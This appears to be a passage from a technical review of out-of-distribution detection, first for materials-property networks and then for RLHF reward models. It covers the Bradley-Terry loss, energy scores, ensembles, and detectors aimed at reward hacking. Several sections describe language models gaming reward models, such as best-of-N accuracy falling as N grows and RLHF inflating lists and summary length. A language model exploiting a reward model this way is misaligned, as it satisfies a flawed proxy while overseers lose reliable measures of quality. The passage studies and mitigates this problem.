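| Refractive index | 52.2 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 7% to 11% |
| Shear modulus (resistance to changes of shape) | 52.4 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 26% to 32% |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 50.4 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 0% to 2% |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.0 | −3% to 0% |
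| Phonon frequency (vibration of the crystal) | 50.2 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 9% to 14% |

### Missed signals and missing signals

Yu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why detectors fail. In a method bottleneck, the features contain a signal that the detectors miss. They place a task in this group if the linear probe has an AUROC of at least 55% and beats the average detector by at least 5 points, as it did for refractive index and shear modulus. In an encoder bottleneck, even the probe stays below 55%, which suggests that the features lack the signal. The other three tasks fall into this group.

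The encoder bottleneck is the better supported of the two. Yu and colleagues measured chance performance by shuffling the familiar and unfamiliar labels, and the probe rarely beat it on those three tasks. The small neural network did no better, so the linear probe's simplicity was not the problem. Still, a probe shows only what that kind of classifier can learn from the available examples, and for phonon frequency each group averaged only about 98 materials.

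The finding of a method bottleneck depends partly on which detector the probe is compared with. The probe beat the average detector by more than it beat the best one, where its lead was only 3 points for refractive index and 4 for shear modulus. Both tasks would count as mixed if the best detector were used. The shuffling test found a clear signal in 16 of 56 combinations for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. In some of these, the probe's AUROC was close to 100% while the best detector's was between 50% and 60%. A better detector could help a lot in those cases but would make no difference in most combinations.

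Yu and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by the information each one requires. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so the network has to represent them, and a probe can then separate oxides from other materials. Bulk modulus depends mostly on density and the average stiffness of the bonds, so a network can predict it well while discarding most details of composition and symmetry. Similarly, a house-price model has to represent floor area, but it doesn't need to represent round walls if they never affected a price in the training data.

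They checked this by comparing the materials' chemical composition without using the network. For the three tasks with an encoder bottleneck, the probe stayed within 2 points of chance even when the familiar and unfamiliar groups had very different compositions. The features had therefore lost a difference that was present in the inputs. A detector that examined the composition might succeed where every detector in the benchmark failed, but Yu and colleagues leave that test for later.

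### Were the unfamiliar materials really unfamiliar?

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a rule dividing materials into two groups does not necessarily create a distribution shift that matters. In several combinations, highly symmetric crystals, which were supposed to be unfamiliar, had compositions closer to the familiar average than a random sample of familiar materials did. The 264 combinations are also not all independent tests, because the paper's definitions of "cubic" and "high symmetry" select exactly the same crystals.

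Prediction error was higher on the unfamiliar group in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In the rest, the network was at least as accurate on unfamiliar materials as on familiar ones, and a user might not want a warning. For bulk modulus and perovskites, average error hardly changed, so the detectors' failure there may have done little harm. Phonon frequency is more worrying because errors rose by 9% to 14% and neither the detectors nor the probes found a signal.

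Even in the 153 combinations where error was higher on unfamiliar materials, the best detector still had a mean AUROC of only 54.9%. It did better where error rose more. In a straight-line fit to these combinations, doubling the error on unfamiliar materials raises the AUROC by about 18 points, although the line explains less than half of the variation. A user cannot check the increase in error in advance, because calculating it requires the true values for the unfamiliar materials.

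Yu and colleagues also tested two detectors on two of the properties, using three other ways of dividing the materials. The AUROCs again stayed within about 5 points of chance. In one test, the unfamiliar materials were those with rare refractive indices. The average error rose from 0.463 to 0.685, but the two detectors had AUROCs of only 50.2% and 50.9%. A material can have an unusual target value without having unusual features, so perhaps no detector of this kind can identify this shift.

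The benchmark includes no ensembles, predicted variances or methods that use earlier layers, so its results don't show whether those would fail too. It also covers only crystals and four network designs. Nobody appears to have tested activation coverage or Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping on these materials, and their results on noisy inputs aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's because both the shifts and the measures differ.

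The detectors were more useful for finding bad predictions than for finding unfamiliar materials. Yu and colleagues rejected the materials that each detector rated as most unusual and measured the errors on the rest. On a scale from 0 (rejecting materials at random) to 1 (always rejecting the worst predictions first), eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. By contrast, in earlier tests of activation coverage, the method recognised noisy inputs but ranked errors on familiar inputs poorly.

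## What follows for reward models, which output a single score?

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. Like a predicted house price, the reward alone doesn't show whether the input resembles the training data. This matters more for rewards than for house prices, because developers train language models to raise the reward, and that training produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

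### Optimising against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. They then train a language model $\pi$ to produce responses with high rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

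where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the language model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty keeps responses close to the starting model's, but the reward model often learned from responses that came from somewhere else.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates $N$ responses to each prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. As $N$ increased, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$.

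Even if a reward model's errors are rare, picking the highest-scoring of many responses can select a bad one. Suppose 1% of responses are bad but get a higher reward than any good response. The chance that at least one of them appears is 15% among 16 responses and 99% among 512. A detector that caught 95% of the bad responses would still leave a 23% chance among 512.

### What the Bradley-Terry loss determines

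Most reward models learn from a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of this preference depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier whose single logit is the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and so do rewards of 102 and 101.

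As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, adding any number $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Best-of-N sampling isn't affected, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. But a reward of 5 could be high for one prompt and low for another, so there is no fixed range for a range check to use. (Reward models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as factuality ratings, don't have this problem.)

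A preference probability near one half is ambiguous as a measure of confidence, because the two responses may be equally good or the reward model may have no basis for comparing them. A single response has no preference probability. A user could compare each response with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, but the probability would just rise with the reward. If the reference has a reward of 0, a bad response with an inflated reward of 6 gets a probability of 99.8%.

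### A baseline study from 2023

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. They treated English as familiar and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German or Spanish.

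Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher reward, so chance is 50%. The model's confidence is the larger of the two preference probabilities, and calibration error is the average gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy at that level of confidence. The last two columns show how well an energy score detected the translated text. All figures are percentages averaged over the three languages.

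| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 | | |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 | 63.1 | 71.5 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 | 72.8 | 71.5 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 | 77.1 | 60.2 |

Translating the responses did much more damage than translating the prompts. LeVine and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model's scores for the summaries depended little on the text being summarised.

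Light changes to the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavier changes, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on unaltered text. Good calibration doesn't mean the model was accurate, since a model that guesses and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that the original human preferences may no longer apply to heavily scrambled summaries.

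### What the energy score over two rewards measures

To detect the shifts, LeVine and colleagues treated the two rewards as the logits of a classifier and computed

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)}\big)$$

A low score is supposed to indicate a familiar pair. This score was chosen because it needs only the model's outputs, and it did better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the randomly altered text.

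Adding the same constant to both rewards changes $S$ but not the loss, as with a classifier's energy score. The constant can differ between prompts, so $S$ could rank the same prompts in opposite orders of familiarity for two reward models with identical preferences.

Classifiers partly avoid this problem because plain gradient descent leaves the sum of their class weight vectors unchanged. A reward model has no such fixed sum because it scores every response with the same weight vector. If training raises the reward for clear writing, two clear responses will both get higher rewards.

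The level of the rewards therefore probably reflects apparent quality more than familiarity. The score $S$ is always within 0.69 of the negative of the higher reward, so it mainly flags pairs in which neither response gets a high reward. Two poor English summaries would score as unfamiliar, and a pair containing a badly overrated response would score as familiar. RLHF pushes rewards up, which lowers $S$ and makes a warning less likely when it should become more likely. The AUROCs of 63% to 77% may mostly show that translation lowered the rewards.

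Eisenstein and colleagues fix the level by adding a small penalty to the loss, proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

This penalty pulls the two rewards towards opposite values, $d/2$ and $-d/2$. If they were exactly opposite, $S$ would depend only on the size of $d$ and would rank pairs just as the MSP does. The penalty removes the arbitrary constant on familiar pairs, but the energy score then gives no information beyond the MSP on those pairs. Nothing keeps the sum of the two rewards near zero on unfamiliar pairs.

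### Disagreement among reward models

The penalty is more useful for ensembles. Suppose one reward model gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. Both models score the first response 2 points higher than the second, yet their rewards for each response differ by 10. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls centring the rewards a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

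Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, using five pre-training seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On familiar data, the models in each group were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue, models with different pre-training seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. On the summaries, disagreement also grew during RLHF.

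Combining five reward models improved best-of-N results on Reddit summaries. Summaries chosen by the largest single models beat the starting language model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pre-training. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Judging with a separate language model revealed more reward hacking after RLHF.

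*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reported more optimistic results in a simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Best-of-N sampling showed no overoptimisation when the ensemble used its lowest reward or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among its members. These rules also reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, but eliminating it required adding a small KL penalty.

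With real human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases in which every member of the ensemble rewarded the same fault:

| Task | Effect of training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Assistant dialogue | The share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries became twice as long, and the longest sequence copied from the post also doubled |
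| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

Reward models in an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data, so subtracting their disagreement from the average reward may not help. Suppose three reward models add 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points for each extra list in an answer. With each list, the average reward grows by 2 points, but the standard deviation grows by only 0.16. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a gain of 1.84 points per list, so the language model keeps adding lists.

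Disagreement can also be uninformative for ordinary responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with response quality, as judged by a stronger reward model. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses found by searching for high disagreement. Penalising disagreement on ordinary responses would therefore mostly add noise.

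The second figure is less surprising than it looks because Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses that the first model rated highly and the second rated poorly. Greater disagreement therefore mostly meant a lower reward from the second model. Still, the results favour using disagreement to flag extreme cases rather than to penalise every response. When they added such responses to the reward model's training data as rejected examples, RLHF improved the language model for two to three times as many steps as before. They acknowledge that their search can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it.

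### Detectors that use the text or the features

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, check whether each response could plausibly have come from the reward model's training data. Reward models usually start as language models whose output layer, a softmax over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), developers replace with a single score. Dai and colleagues keep both. They train the softmax to predict the next token in the training responses, and they call a new response unsupported if it contains any token with a probability of zero. (A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the test needs a small cutoff.)

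Dai and colleagues collected responses from throughout RLHF and compared each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. They used a larger reward model as the standard. The original reward model agreed with it on 75.9% of supported comparisons but only 58.1% of unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training. When they assigned unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during RLHF, the language model produced few of them. Its responses were also better, by the same standard, than those from any of five alternative methods, including two that used ensembles.

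A test that fails a whole response because of one unsupported token will fail long responses more often. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, the test fails 10% of responses with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000. It could also miss the list problem that the ensembles failed to solve. About 8% of the preference data contained lists, so the tokens that form a list probably count as supported.

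Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, add a separate classification layer to a frozen reward model, so its rewards don't change. They chose a model that picked the better response in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of comparisons about mathematics and code. The new layer learned to distinguish chat from mathematics and code using the reward model's final-layer features. It classified 95.2% of test examples correctly after training on real mathematics and code, and 94.8% when a language model had written those examples instead.

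These features carried a usable signal, unlike most of those in the materials benchmark. But chat and code are easy to tell apart, and someone still has to choose which kinds of unfamiliar text to generate. Abbas and colleagues did not test the layer on responses that had drifted during RLHF, though they suggest it might help detect when reward hacking begins.

The method of Yu, Wu and Block needs no unfamiliar examples. They train a second network, the predictor $P$, to reproduce the activations $T$ in one of the reward model's layers on typical responses. The predictor should make larger errors on atypical responses, so they subtract its error from the reward:

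$$r(x,y) - \lambda \, \|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K training problems and tested best-of-N sampling on three sets of problems. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy at the best $N$ and then at $N = 512$.

| Test set | Reward only | Predictor error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
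| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The combination nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked better than combining them. This shows both that the reward was unreliable on those problems and that the predictor's error was useful. The predictor's target also mattered. When it learned to reproduce a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$ was at most 74.9%. The language model stayed fixed in all these tests, so it could not learn to produce bad responses that get both a high reward and a low predictor error.

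### Uncertainty estimates in 2026

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a distribution over rewards instead of one number. It derives rules for using that distribution in RLHF and describes the existing ways of combining ensembles as heuristics. The distribution still has to be accurate for unfamiliar responses, and other regression networks often predicted the wrong variance for unfamiliar inputs.

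An uncertainty estimate for each reward would at least clarify what a preference probability near one half means. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval of plausible rewards and calculates the lowest and highest preference probabilities that the intervals for two responses allow. Suppose two responses both have a reward of 1. If each reward is uncertain by 0.1, the probability lies between 45% and 55%, so the responses are about equally good. If each is uncertain by 2, it lies between 2% and 98%, so either response could be much better.

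*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian last layer, and no method was consistently the best. The size of the underlying language model and its earlier training mattered more. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but not on one of the three training datasets. It calculates the uncertainty of a response with features $z$ as

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

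where the sum runs over the training pairs. The free constant causes trouble here too. A feature that records only the topic of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of every difference. However many training pairs cover that topic, the formula treats the feature as if the model had never seen it. *RewardUQ* evaluated all the methods on a fixed set of comparisons and did not use them in RLHF.

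*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals gave inconsistent results across three preference datasets, although they generally beat selecting responses at random. The paper's own calibrated method did best. In one comparison, it cut the average error on the most confident half of predictions from 0.052 to 0.016.

Different signs that an input is out of distribution can also contradict each other. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models that had first learned directly from preference data, where a setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the training is. As $\beta$ increased, the models' responses moved closer to the centre of the reward model's training data in feature space, but the reward ensemble's uncertainty rose. Both trends held at all the settings tested. The paper attributes the uncertainty to less varied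 responses combined with disagreement within the ensemble. Another possible reason is that the centre of the training data is only an average, so a response can be close to it without resembling any training example.
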